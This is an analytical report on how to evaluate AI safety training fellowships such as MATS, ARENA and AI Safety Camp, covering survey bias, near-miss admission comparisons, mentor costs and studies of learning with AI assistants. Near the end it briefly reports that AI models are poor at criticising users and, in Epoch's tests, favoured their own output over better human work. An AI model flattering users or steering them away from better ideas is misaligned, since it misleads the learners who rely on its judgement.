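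A low response rate can make a program look more successful than it is. If only 30 of a program's 100 graduates respond, and 24 of those 30 have jobs in the field, the program can report a success rate of 80%. If none of the other 70 found such a job, the true rate is 24%.

The auditor also found that LASR Labs, a research program, claims only in recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. The programs that publish full reports, such as MATS and ARENA, give more modest figures and discuss their limitations.

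MATS reported that 30% of the former fellows it surveyed in 2024 would have taken part without a stipend, which was $4,800 a month in summer 2023. The auditor suspected a large selection effect from this, arguing that people willing to do a research fellowship unpaid are the most likely to have found their way into alignment research anyway. This is plausible but weak evidence, since people might also be willing to come unpaid because they expect to learn things they couldn't learn elsewhere, or because they have savings.

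### AI Safety Camp and ML4Good

AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into small teams that work on a research project for a few weeks. It was the only program in the audit that had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. In *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, Holton and Yagudin (2024) tried to count the people who became AI safety researchers because of the camp. They surveyed former participants and looked up the publications of 101 people from three online camps.

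| Measure | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Survey respondents who work on AI safety, at least as a side project | 17 of 24 | 71% |
| Participants whose first AI publication came after the camp, not counting their camp project | 21 of 101 | 21% |
| Survey respondents who called the camp pivotal in starting alignment research | 4 of 24 | 17% |
| Participants with a first publication, little earlier research experience and a plausible change of career | 8 of 101 | 8% |
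| People who called the camp pivotal, if it was pivotal for nobody who didn't reply | 4 of 249 | 1.6% |

Holton and Yagudin trusted the 8% figure most and estimated a range of 5–10%, with 70% confidence. They put the cost at roughly $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher. Holton had expected almost everyone to be already on their way into the field, and was surprised to find several clear cases of people who changed direction.

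The range is much more believable than the 71% figure, but it was still estimated without a comparison group. Some of the eight might have started publishing without the camp, and the camp might have been decisive for some of the people with research experience whom Holton and Yagudin left out. Two directors of Arb Research, the firm that did the assessment, attended the camp, and one of them is Yagudin. The assessment discloses this and says that Holton's investigation was independent.

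In response to the audit, ML4Good, which runs short AI safety bootcamps, published an impact assessment it had previously used only in a funding application. Jack S, its programme director, says that the assessment includes the alumni survey's response rate and the full cost per outcome, and that ML4Good tried to estimate outcomes for people who didn't reply. ML4Good chose its measures before surveying its alumni, though not before the courses ran. It has no comparison group yet, but aims to have one for its next cohort.

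### Following up the people who just missed out

The auditor's remedy was to compare the people a program only just admitted with those it only just rejected. Both groups wanted to join enough to apply, and they had similar scores, so they should resemble each other much more than fellows resemble the general public. Economists have used designs like this to study early-career research grants and start-up accelerators.

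A program could do most of this with records it already has. It would first choose an outcome, such as full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision, and publish that choice and the planned analysis. Otherwise it could try several outcomes and report the most flattering one, or keep the study private if the result was disappointing.

Next, the program would use scores from past rounds to pick out the applicants just above and just below the threshold. Applicants gave their details for an admissions decision, so the program would need their consent or a documented legal basis to use the data this way. Anyone who turned down an offer should stay in the admitted group. People often decline because they have found a job, so leaving them out would make the program look worse than it is.

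Someone who doesn't know who was admitted would then look up what each person does now. Jobs and papers are mostly public, so the study wouldn't depend on rejected applicants answering a survey. The program would compare the two groups. If 75% of the admitted applicants and 60% of the rejected ones work in the field, admission probably raised the chance of working in it by about 15 percentage points for people near the threshold.

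This simple comparison still slightly favours the program, because the admitted applicants had somewhat higher scores. A regression discontinuity design corrects for that by estimating how outcomes rise with scores on each side of the threshold, then measuring any jump at the threshold. If there is no jump, admission made no difference to people at the threshold.

### How alike near-miss applicants are

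The comparison works best if small differences in score mean little. Lawrence Chan obtained a senior researcher's retrospective ratings of how promising 60 junior AI safety researchers had seemed at first and later on. On a ten-point scale, the average change was only 0.05, but the changes had a standard deviation of 1.37. The two who turned out strongest had initially seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average".

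If the changes in ratings were independent and followed a bell curve, two people whose first ratings were half a point apart would have about a 40% chance of swapping places later. The chance would be about 30% with a one-point gap and 6% with a three-point gap. Ratings like these can separate strong candidates from weak ones but are poor at showing which of two similar candidates is better.

These are one person's impressions, and hindsight may have affected the remembered first ratings. A program's own scores could be more reliable, since they combine several tests, or less reliable if its reviewers disagree about what they are looking for. A program can check for such disagreement by comparing two reviewers' scores for the same applications.

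Near-miss applicants may be just as able as those admitted, but they have also been rejected. In *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*, Chan mentions a few people who gave up on AI safety after MATS or another program turned them down. Chan was twice rejected for an internship at OpenAI without an interview, but went on to a research career anyway. If rejection drives people out of the field, comparing near-miss applicants with those admitted will overstate the effect of the program's teaching, because a more encouraging rejection letter might have removed that difference.

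Rejected applicants can also join other programs. Among more than 600 people who had attended at least one of nine major fellowships, 21.5% had attended more than one. If people MATS rejects go to similar programs and do well, the comparison will suggest that MATS makes little difference, even if all the programs teach people a lot. The comparison would measure how much better MATS is than the applicants' next-best option, which is more useful to someone choosing where to apply than to a funder deciding whether to support fellowships at all.

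### The sample problem

Suppose admission raises the share of people working in the field from 60% to 75%. For an 80% chance of detecting this, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the number needed in each group is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.15² ≈ 149

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. A program therefore needs about 150 people just above its threshold and 150 just below it.

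A study comparing applicants just above and just below the admission threshold would have to combine several cohorts. ARENA's bootcamps have fewer than 30 participants each, so the study would need more than five courses even if every participant counted as close to the threshold. At MATS, it would need four cohorts if 40 of the 120 fellows in a large cohort were close enough. With only 40 people on each side of the threshold, the study could reliably detect a rise from 60% to about 86%, but would probably miss anything much smaller.

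A regression discontinuity design needs more people because it has to separate the effect of admission from the effect of the score that decided it. If scores are spread evenly on both sides of the threshold and outcomes change linearly with score, the design needs about four times as many people, or 600 per group. The admitted group alone would take all the fellows from five MATS cohorts of 120.

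Pooling several programs would give researchers a larger sample. AI safety research programs had an estimated 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026. If a quarter of them were near their program's admission threshold, the admitted group would include at least 500 people from that year alone. Each program scores applicants differently, so researchers would compare admitted and rejected applicants within each program and then average the results. They could also see when someone rejected by one program had attended another.

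The average would be better evidence than any of these programs has now, but it would hide differences between them. If half of the programs raised their graduates' chances by 30 percentage points and the other half had no effect, the pooled result would be 15 points, which would be wrong for every program.

### MATS's objections

Ryan Kidd, who co-founded and runs MATS, replied to the audit by arguing that MATS mainly aims to get people into AI safety careers sooner, rather than to be the only reason they get there. Someone who reaches a good job in one year instead of three is a success for MATS, but a study that checks only after three years would find no benefit. In 2024 Kidd said that producing a researcher takes a long time, that many people drop out, and that newcomers often need a small group of mentors to teach them things that are hard to write down.

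He also pointed out that anyone with a better offer would presumably take it, since MATS pays less than many jobs and is less prestigious than a full-time position at a leading safety organisation. He said that many rejected applicants are also skilled but can't find anything better than working independently. This suggests that fellows expect MATS to help them more than their alternatives would, but it doesn't show that MATS does, or by how much.

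Focusing on speed makes it easier to compare admitted applicants with those who narrowly missed admission. A program could record how many months each person in both groups took to find a first job in the field. If admitted applicants typically took 8 months and the others took 14, but the two groups had equal employment rates after three years, the program would have sped people up without adding anyone to the field. Recording dates would also probably reveal a benefit with fewer people than checking only whether each person had a job at 18 months, because dates carry more information.

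Kidd also argues that mentors effectively choose the MATS fellows. The mentors are volunteers who want to work only with the best people. Strong mentors are much rarer than strong fellows, so MATS can't risk wasting their time or driving them away by assigning them people at random. Kidd expects human-level AI within a few years and thinks even slightly worse fellows could do serious damage by taking up the best mentors' time. The most important results, such as new organisations, senior jobs and influential research, also tend to appear 6 to 18 months after the program, which he considers a long time to wait.

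These are good reasons for MATS to be wary of a randomised trial, but they don't apply to a study of past applicants. Nobody would have to mentor someone they hadn't chosen, and enough time has passed to see how the earlier cohorts turned out. The analysis would be complicated because each mentor chooses separately, so MATS has no single admission threshold. But mentors rank their applicants, so MATS could compare the last person each mentor took with the next person on that mentor's list.

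Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety work, has investigated MATS's impact in detail several times without publishing the results. He thinks the funder's staff may be better at judging impact than outside evaluators, because they understand the research and the field's strategy. The programs ultimately aim to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. Nobody can observe that risk directly, and experts disagree even about whether training models on human feedback has made AI safer, so a count of graduates' jobs and papers could be misleading.

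The last point is right, and a near-miss study wouldn't address it. But MATS already publishes figures on jobs and papers, so it is reasonable to ask how many of those the program caused. Outsiders can't check or learn from the unpublished evaluations, and a funder choosing between grants may not be measuring what would have happened without the program. Kidd agrees that a capable independent team would be better than an internal review, and says he would pay for one if he didn't have an obvious conflict of interest. He also suggests a database that tracks the careers of everyone in AI safety, which would make near-miss comparisons much easier.

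### A lottery for places

Random admissions are possible in other fields. Athey and Palikot (2026), in *Effective and Scalable Programs to Facilitate Labor Market Transitions for Women in Technology*, randomised admission to two programs that had more applicants than places. One gave participants a mentor, and the other, Challenges, had them build a portfolio. After twelve months, mentoring had raised the share with a technology job by 15 percentage points and Challenges by 11. The programs helped different kinds of people, so the four-point gap isn't a general measure of what a mentor adds.

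Athey and Palikot also found that an algorithm assigning people to the two programs did 11% better than experts who selected people for mentoring. Experts may be better at spotting the strongest applicants than those who would gain most, who aren't always the same people. MATS's mentors also want fellows who will do good research, a reasonable goal but different from helping newcomers as much as possible.

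MATS could limit a lottery to applicants its mentors consider equally good, and announce it in advance. One suggestion in the discussion of the audit was that applicants who lose the lottery should get a certificate saying they qualified. This would also help separate the benefit of the training from the benefit of being selected, because they could show employers that they had qualified even though they hadn't attended.

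### The strongest applicants

Comparing applicants who were barely admitted with those who were barely rejected measures a program's effect only on people near the cutoff. An organiser who rates applicants for ML4Good wrote that a course of 15 people is mostly run for the best three, who often have more impact than the other 12 combined. Organisers can't tell in advance exactly who those three will be, but they rarely come from the bottom tenth of those admitted. The comparison would leave out people like them, because every program would have accepted them.

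The auditor replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so a program may make the most difference to weaker ones. This is plausible for getting a job, but less so for rarer achievements. One former fellow told MATS that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, wouldn't exist without the program. If so, that case could matter more than helping a whole cohort find jobs slightly faster, and a threshold study would miss it.

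A result about applicants near the admissions threshold is most useful for deciding whether to admit 70 people instead of 60. A funder deciding whether a program should exist would also need to know what it does for the strongest applicants, and could perhaps find out by asking their collaborators and employers what would have happened without it.

### Jobs and employers

A program can help its own graduates without adding anyone to the field. Imagine ten admitted applicants and ten near-misses competing for ten jobs. Without the program, employers would hire five from each group. With it, they hire eight of the admitted applicants and two of the near-misses. Comparing the groups' hiring rates, 80% and 20%, suggests a benefit of 60 percentage points, but the program raised the admitted group's rate by only 30 points, from 50% to 80%, and didn't change the total number of people working in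 the field.

This problem is smaller when employers struggle to find good people, because a graduate who fills a post that would otherwise stay empty is a real addition. Hiring managers could say who else was in the final round and whether they would have hired that person. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, has collected some evidence of this kind, and reported 15 placements in which an employer hired somebody it hadn't otherwise been considering.

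Programs can also help employers by selecting good candidates, even if they teach them nothing. MATS narrows thousands of applicants to about 120 fellows, and an employer who trusts its judgement can skip much of that work. Employers could estimate this benefit by working out what it would have cost them to find the same people. It is a reason to pay for good admissions tests but not for three months of mentoring.

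### Self-study's missing failures

The selection problem is worse for self-study because nobody counts the people who give up. If the self-taught researchers Chan knows are 20 out of 40 people who tried, self-study works very well, but if they are 20 out of 2,000, it hardly works at all. Even counting everyone who started wouldn't allow a fair comparison with MATS, whose fellows have passed a long application process and agreed to work full-time.

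Applicants who narrowly missed admission would make a much better self-study group, because they are motivated, have test scores on record, and often have to continue on their own. ARENA is in the best position to try this, since the applicants it rejects can still use the same exercises. It could ask those who narrowly missed admission how much of the material they completed, and look up what they were doing 18 months later. It could then compare its bootcamp with self-study among similar people, including those who gave up on the material.

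## Mentor time, cost and the order of training

A thousand more people could read ARENA's exercises at almost no extra cost. Adding a thousand bootcamp participants would require desks, beds and teaching assistants, and adding a thousand MATS fellows would require experienced researchers willing to meet them every week. So even if mentoring teaches each person more, it could be a worse use of an expert's time than writing a curriculum.

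### Applicants and places

The ARENA bootcamp is about as hard to get into as MATS, even though anyone can read its exercises. ARENA had 571 applicants for its latest course, up from about 370 for the January course. Of the 571, 27 (5%) started and 26 finished. MATS received 2,210 completed applications for summer 2026 and made about 120 offers (also 5%), according to *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, part of the anonymous analysis of MATS's records.

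MATS has been adding places, but applications have grown faster. In winter 2024–25 it received 878 applications and took 77 fellows. A year and a half later it had 2.5 times as many applications and 1.6 times as many places. It now takes about 300 fellows a year across three programs, according to its job advertisement *(Senior) Program Manager, Mentor Selection* (2026).

A commenter on *Should I apply to a 3.5% acceptance rate fellowship?* guesses that acceptance rates in AI safety have stayed roughly constant for two years because programs have grown with demand. Pivotal, another research fellowship, grew from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025. But MATS's acceptance rate fell from about 9% to 5% between the two cohorts above.

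### What the money pays for

A written curriculum costs little to distribute, but keeping it current takes a lot of work. ARENA says that techniques in AI safety can become obsolete within months. Its founder, head teaching assistant and program lead all wrote new material for the latest course. Participants still asked for more on coding with AI agents, red-teaming and scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise AI systems on tasks they can't easily check themselves). One participant wondered whether the course should spend less time on interpretability because the industry's priorities had changed. The people best able to answer that question could often be mentoring instead.

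A bootcamp also needs space. Four participants said LISA's office had become so crowded that it was hard to concentrate, and everyone's housing was 40 minutes away. Some wanted to book one-to-one sessions with teaching assistants, which would take more teaching time per participant.

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave ARENA £817,200, or about $1 million, in 2025. The announcement doesn't include the number of courses funded, but ARENA counts its January 2026 course as part of its "2025 grant period". The grant came to about $18,000 per place if it paid for two courses of 28 people, or about $12,000 if it paid for three. Some of the money presumably went on the public exercises, which also benefit people who never attend.

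In November 2025, MATS put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800, which is probably too low now. In summer 2026, MATS offered each fellow a $15,000 stipend for 12 weeks and $12,000 for computing. The stipend rises to $1,600 a week from January 2027, or $19,200 for 12 weeks, according to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*. The computing budget rises to $24,000 for summer 2027. If the $40,800 included the summer 2026 amounts, and other costs such as housing and meals haven't changed, an additional fellow now costs about $57,000. Some will cost more, since MATS allows fellows on technical tracks up to $16,000 a month for computing in the winter 2027 program.

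At the older figure, a 12-week MATS place cost $3,400 a week, while a five-week ARENA place cost between $2,400 and $3,600 a week. MATS therefore seems to cost more per person mainly because it lasts longer. But the MATS figure is the cost of adding one more fellow, so it leaves out the program's fixed costs. It probably also leaves out most of the cost of mentoring, because the mentors are volunteers.

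### An example of mentor time

In 2023 MATS reported that mentors often had only one or two hours a week to talk with fellows about their research. If a mentor spends two hours a week on each fellow, including messages and drafts, that comes to 24 hours per fellow over 12 weeks. A cohort of 120 would need 2,880 hours of mentoring, about a year and a half of one researcher's full-time work.

Suppose a researcher spends 200 hours writing a guide with exercises, and 500 people read it. The researcher could have mentored eight fellows in that time.

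| Use of the researcher's time | Hours per learner |
|---|---|
| Mentoring one fellow for two hours a week | 24 |
| Mentoring three fellows together for two hours a week | 8 |
| Writing the guide, if 50 readers do the exercises and only they count | 4 |
| Writing the guide, counting all 500 readers | 0.4 |

If all 500 readers count, the guide is the better use of time as long as the average reader gains more than a sixtieth of what a fellow gains from individual mentoring. If only the 50 who do the exercises benefit, they have to gain more than a sixth as much as a fellow on average. That seems likely for a skill such as debugging, but much less likely for deciding when to drop a project. If readers learn almost none of that from a text, having more of them won't help much.

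The guide also goes out of date. If revising it takes 100 hours a year, that is as much time as mentoring four fellows. Mentors already keep up with new methods as part of their own research.

Mentors also benefit. SPAR, a part-time remote program, tells prospective mentors that they will get help with their own projects, and many keep working with their mentees afterwards. A mentor whose fellow runs a useful experiment may therefore lose much less than 24 hours overall, or even save time.

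Applicants' time is easier to overlook. MATS said that applying to its autumn 2026 program took one to two hours. If each of the 2,210 summer applicants spent two hours on the first stage, they spent 4,420 hours in total, more than the mentors in this example would spend on the whole cohort.

Given these numbers, a mentor who explains the same thing to every new fellow should probably write it down once and use the meetings for questions about each fellow's own project.

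### Are mentors scarce?

In late 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people AI safety organisations need. They described a shortage of senior researchers who could supervise junior ones. Even an organisation with money to hire can't grow quickly, because each senior person can supervise only a few people before quality suffers. It therefore looks for people who need little supervision, and trusts a reference from a respected colleague more than an interview or a publication. Some larger organisations could have supervised more people but couldn't get approval to hire them.

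Teichman's report summarizes impressions, and MATS has an interest in a conclusion that makes fellowships look valuable. But the problem could be large. If 2,000 of the estimated 2,000 to 2,500 graduates of research programs in 2026 took jobs and each needed two hours of supervision a week, 500 senior people would have to spend a day a week supervising them. The real number is smaller, because some graduates return to their studies or join another program. Still, if fellowships expand and the supply of supervisors doesn't, more people may get a fellowship and then be turned down for a job.

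MATS's own records, however, suggest that it has more willing mentors than it can use. For winter 2024–25, MATS heard from 87 prospective mentors, who wanted 223 fellows between them. It planned for 80 fellows and accepted 38 of the mentors. For summer 2025, 115 people applied to be mentors, and MATS ran the program with 57. The acceptance rate for mentors fell to 27% the following winter. The job advertisement says that funding, offices, housing and research managers limit how many fellows MATS can take. MATS hadn't planned for 143 of the fellows whom mentors wanted in winter 2024–25. At $40,800 each, they would have cost about $5.8 million.

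MATS seems to have plenty of people willing to mentor, but fewer whom it rates highly. Twelve advisers rated the mentors out of 10. MATS generally took those with an average of at least 7, and added some rated between 5 and 7 to get a wider range of research. Some of the mentors it chose then took fewer fellows than it offered them, and it filled only 77 of its 80 places despite having a waiting list. MATS also still looks for mentors, which is one of the main duties in the advertisement.

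The interviews and the mentor applications are also about different commitments. A researcher may be willing to give a fellow two hours a week for three months but have no time to manage a new employee for years. More money could therefore pay for more fellowships fairly quickly without doing much to help graduates find jobs.

Programs could also accept less experienced mentors. SPAR usually looks for mentors with about as much research experience as a late-stage PhD student or a MATS fellow, and lets them choose to give between 2 and 10 hours a week. Junior mentors must propose projects close to their existing research, which seems a sensible precaution. One SPAR round in 2025 took about 300 people, roughly three times as many as a MATS cohort, although the SPAR participants worked part-time and without a stipend. The finding that biology students improved more in laboratories with active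 postdocs gives some reason to think mentors needn't be very senior.

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of SPAR participants who had junior mentors with those who had senior ones. SPAR could begin one with its own records, though it would have to account for stronger applicants choosing better-known mentors. MATS already uses fellows' ratings and later careers to decide which mentors to invite back, so it could check whether mentors its advisers rated 6 do worse than those they rated 8. If they don't, MATS could safely accept many more mentors.

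Teichman's interviewees also suggested getting more out of supervision by having every mentor write a structured assessment of each fellow's research taste, speed, communication and independence. Employers would then have less to find out for themselves. Each assessment might take an hour or two to write, and several employers could use it.

Some interviewees also wanted four-week work trials, which could screen four or five times as many candidates but would produce less research. Others said that even three months was often too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who works well only under close supervision. A four-week trial would therefore be a poor test of independence, and mentors would spend their time selecting people instead of teaching them.

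### Curriculum first, project second

Newcomers often take an introductory course such as BlueDot's, then ARENA, then a part-time project at SPAR, and then apply to MATS. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* sorts programs in a similar order, with ARENA and SPAR one level below MATS and the Anthropic and OpenAI fellowships. Its author says the placements are partly intuition, and one commenter strongly disagreed with some of them.

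The order makes sense because it can save mentors' time. Otherwise, a fellow might spend one of 12 weekly meetings learning why their training code fails, which an automatic test could have helped with. But learners can also spend too long preparing, so Nanda wants people to start small projects after a month at most.

It is unclear how many people complete the whole sequence. ARENA says in its call for applicants that its graduates have gone on to MATS, LASR Labs and Pivotal, but it doesn't say how many, and there seems to be no other count. ARENA's report on the latest course counts people who have jobs or plan to apply for them, but has no separate category for fellowships. Six of the 26 people had a full-time job in AI safety lined up, and all had received the offer before the course began. Each course has fewer than 30 people, so ARENA could write to the rest to find out where they went.

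Some people take these steps in reverse order. Eight of the latest 26 participants came to ARENA from AI safety work or fellowships, a category that includes independent researchers and people who had just finished another program. ARENA says people already working on AI safety came to deepen their machine learning skills.

A single project can easily leave gaps in a researcher's skills. Someone who spends three months testing models through an API may learn to design a good evaluation without ever training a network. They then arrive at a bootcamp knowing which skills they lack and what they would use them for, which a complete beginner can't know. But their mentor may already have spent hours helping them work around those gaps.

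Doing the exercises first is probably the better default, because mentor time is harder to expand than access to a text. But someone who already has a mentor shouldn't turn down a project to finish the curriculum, since they can do the relevant exercises when the project requires them.

### After a rejection

MATS encourages people it rejects to apply again and says it routinely accepts candidates after many attempts. But applicants need to know what was wrong with their last application to improve before the next one, and programs differ a lot in how much feedback they give.

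*How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* compares rejection letters from more than 20 organisations. A few organisations sent only some generic sentences. ML4Good has seven versions of its letter, including ones for applicants who narrowly missed out and for those who are overqualified. One applicant who reached the third stage at MATS received long, personal feedback on their work test, much of it written by a language model. Lateral Workshop, an introductory program, tells its strongest unsuccessful applicants that they came close. This is useful because someone who narrowly missed a place should probably apply again soon, while someone who was far off should first build up their skills.

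Almost half of the letters recommended BlueDot, which is little help to someone who has already taken its courses. People in that position can enter a research hackathon, join a local group or work through ARENA's exercises with others, none of which requires getting into a selective program. They can also publish their work so that strangers can criticise it and the next program they apply to can assess it.

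Asking an expert for a little time may work better than asking for mentoring. A newcomer could reproduce a published result, try one extension, and email the authors a precise question about something that didn't work. About half of the authors Raff wrote to replied, but they had reason to care about their own papers, so a general request for career advice would probably get fewer replies.

Two rejected applicants could give each other regular feedback by meeting every week, showing each other their plots, and looking for more mundane explanations of each other's results. They may not know which questions matter most to the field, but a careful beginner could have spotted the problem with the lie-detecting probe.

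## How AI assistants change both kinds of training

A newcomer who can't find a mentor or a study partner can ask an AI assistant the same questions. The assistant can explain an error message at any hour, write the code for an experiment, or comment on a research idea. Most of the controlled studies examine people who let it write code, and the results give some reason for caution.

### The assistant as a tutor

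A learner who has applied the softmax along the wrong axis can paste their code into an AI assistant, ask what each axis stands for, and keep asking until the answer makes sense. Until recently, learners needed a teaching assistant for this, because a text can't answer their questions.

Nanda's 2025 advice on interpretability includes instructions for learning with an AI model. He tells people to give the model the paper they are reading or the source code of the library they are using, because its answers are much better when it has the relevant material. He then has them explain a technique back to the model in their own words, ask what they got wrong, and repeat until they get it right. They can also ask for coding exercises in ARENA's style, with blank functions and tests.

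Models are bad at criticising the person they are talking to, so Nanda suggests pretending that somebody else wrote the explanation and wants brutally honest comments. He thinks this probably won't work for finding holes in a research argument, but might help. To catch factual errors, he gives one model's answer to another and asks for criticism.

Nanda expected this advice to go out of date quickly. The models he recommended, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, now have much stronger successors, and AI companies have moved further towards agents that write whole features on their own. He already thought such agents were bad for learning because they make it easy to skip reading the code. His study methods don't depend on a particular model, so they probably still work. Since he wrote, researchers have begun to measure how much it matters whether a learner asks for explanations or finished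 code.

### Shorter estimates for interpretability

Any speedup in self-study from AI tutors might show up in ARENA's surveys. Participants in the autumn 2025 course guessed that learning the interpretability material on their own would have taken an average of 3.5 weeks. The average guess fell to 3.2 weeks in the January 2026 course and 2.4 in the latest one.

| Estimated weeks of self-study | Autumn 2025 | January 2026 | May–June 2026 |
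|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamentals | 2.5 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Interpretability | 3.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Evaluations | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Total | 10.8 | 9.4 | 9.6 |

AI is a weak explanation for the fall in the interpretability estimate, the only one that fell both times. Better tutors should also help people learn reinforcement learning, which involves a lot of code and mathematics too, but the reinforcement learning estimate ended where it began.

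The curriculum also changed, and some people in the latest course didn't finish its expanded interpretability material. Participants estimated how long it would take to reach their own final level, which the latest group rated lower than the January group did. That lower level can't be the whole explanation, because the autumn group rated its final level lower still and gave the longest estimate. The latest group also had 12 people with a doctorate or working on one, compared with seven in each earlier course, and such people may be more confident about learning alone. ARENA could narrow down the explanations by asking participants whether they had imagined studying with an AI assistant.

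### Learning less by finishing more

Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran an experiment on coding with AI as part of the Anthropic Fellows Program, reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They recruited 52 people who regularly used Python and gave them two short tasks with Trio, a library none of them had used. A random half could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write complete solutions. Everyone had up to 35 minutes, was told to work as fast as possible, and then took a 14-question quiz on Trio without AI.

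The group with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.01). People with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could easily be due to chance, though all of them completed both tasks and four people without it ran out of time.

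The gap was widest on debugging questions. People without the assistant ran into more errors and had to fix them, and Shen and Tamkin think this is why they learned more. The two researchers also watched the screen recordings and sorted people by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
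| Asked a question or two, then let it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it check or fix their code repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked only conceptual questions | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

The 12 people who relied on the assistant for code or debugging averaged about 33%. The 12 who used it to understand Trio averaged about 69%, roughly the same as people who had no assistant. These groups are small, and people chose their own approach, so the ones who asked for explanations may have been more motivated. But the worst result is a warning for anyone studying ARENA alone, because the easiest way to finish an exercise is to paste each failed test into an assistant until the code passes. The people who did something similar were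 the slowest and the least able to answer questions afterwards.

The trial lasted about an hour and the quiz came straight afterwards, so the trial can't show what people would remember a month later. The participants were also earning a flat fee and trying to finish quickly, whereas someone doing ARENA's exercises wants to learn from them. But Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be larger with coding agents, because people no longer have to think about the problem to write a question.

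Other research has mostly found similar effects. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews controlled experiments in which AI help often improved people's work at the time but left their later performance without it the same or worse. Results varied a lot with how the help was designed. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with help on request, then alone again. Those who had requested help did worse in the final round, though they may already have been struggling. People also asked for more help when it was easier to get, so a small obstacle, such as having to write down a guess first, might keep learners from asking too soon.

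*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 2018 to 2025. People whose practice looked more AI-assisted generally improved more slowly. This wasn't true of users linked to teams for two major international contests that ban AI. Perhaps strong programmers know how to learn from an assistant, or perhaps people who let AI replace their practice don't qualify for the teams.

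AI tutors can also be designed to withhold complete solutions. *AI Cosmos* (2026) randomly assigned 54 learners to an ordinary assistant, a tutor that wouldn't supply complete solutions, or a tutor with the same restriction and a workbench for writing, running and debugging code. The workbench group improved most in both of the study's curriculum tracks. Each group had only 7 to 11 people per track, and the system's developers ran the study. Still, the result suggests that a tutor that withholds solutions works better when learners have to get code running themselves, as they do in ARENA's exercises.

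### What employers want

AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, so newcomers hired there will write much less of it by hand than they might expect from ARENA's exercises. In the 23 interviews that MATS held in late 2025, some teams at these companies said their way of working had "completely changed" in three years. Organisations expected that within two to five years they would need fewer junior people to carry out technical work and more people who could judge what was worth doing and direct AI systems.

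MATS distinguishes iterators, who quickly run experiments within an existing research agenda, from connectors, who start new agendas. At the time of its report, technical organisations mostly wanted iterators, but a majority expected connectors to become more valuable within two years. In a reply below the report, MATS added that AI companies still want iterators but expect AI to take over most of those skills within a few years. The companies are therefore looking for people who are partly connectors, or at least iterators with "extreme research taste".

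Most beginners start by carrying out somebody else's idea and slowly develop research taste along the way. If an AI agent can do the assigned project, a mentor has less practical reason to give it to a beginner, who then loses a chance to develop that taste. Programs may then have to justify such projects as training, even when the mentor could get the result sooner without a fellow.

Programming knowledge still matters, though. The interviewees still wanted people to have the kind of deeper machine learning training that bootcamps offer. They said experienced engineers get more out of AI tools because they notice and correct badly designed code, while junior engineers often accept it and build something that has to be rewritten. These are impressions and forecasts, and MATS hadn't checked how accurate its similar 2024 report turned out to be. But the interviewees' views fit Shen and Tamkin's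 finding that debugging suffered most.

ARENA's participants have asked for teaching on coding with agents, and some of this could be taught in ARENA's usual format. Learners could receive an agent-written experiment that runs without errors but contains a planted mistake, such as training and testing a probe on some of the same examples. An automatic test could check whether they had fixed it. It would be harder to test whether learners had asked an agent for a worthwhile experiment.

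### Can an assistant replace a mentor's judgement?

Unlike a written guide, an AI assistant can comment on a learner's own plot or draft. In *PaperMentor*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turned established researchers' writing advice into a tool that comments on drafts in Overleaf, an online editor for papers. The tool's 12 agents check things like phrasing, formatting and consistent terminology, so authors get relevant advice on their own sentences while they can still change them.

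*METIS* (2026) describes a more ambitious assistant, meant to take undergraduates from a rough idea to a conference paper. It checks whether an idea is new and feasible, helps plan the research, and suggests further experiments for a draft. The evaluation covers each stage separately, which helps show where the advice is poor. But good advice on one project doesn't show that the student has learned to choose the next. Testing that would require taking the assistant away and seeing what the student chose. No trial seems to have done this, or to have compared an AI research mentor with a human one.

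Tests of whether AI can do research work reveal more about its judgement. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI graded models on its own tasks, including planning research projects, by the standards it applies to people. The two best models averaged 65%. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported about 82% for Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and 65% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. None of the six models met Epoch's standard for an employee on any task.

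In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. That preference would be particularly harmful in a mentor, because the model might talk a newcomer out of an idea better than its own. But these weaknesses may not last long if the best score really rose by 17 points in a month.

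A mentor also doesn't have to do the whole project. In the invented meeting about the lie-detecting probe, the useful question was whether the false answers differed from the true ones in some simpler way. A good assistant could probably ask that if the fellow showed it some answers as well as the plot. It would help less with the decision to drop the comparison of training methods, and it would have no information about the larger version another group was about to publish.

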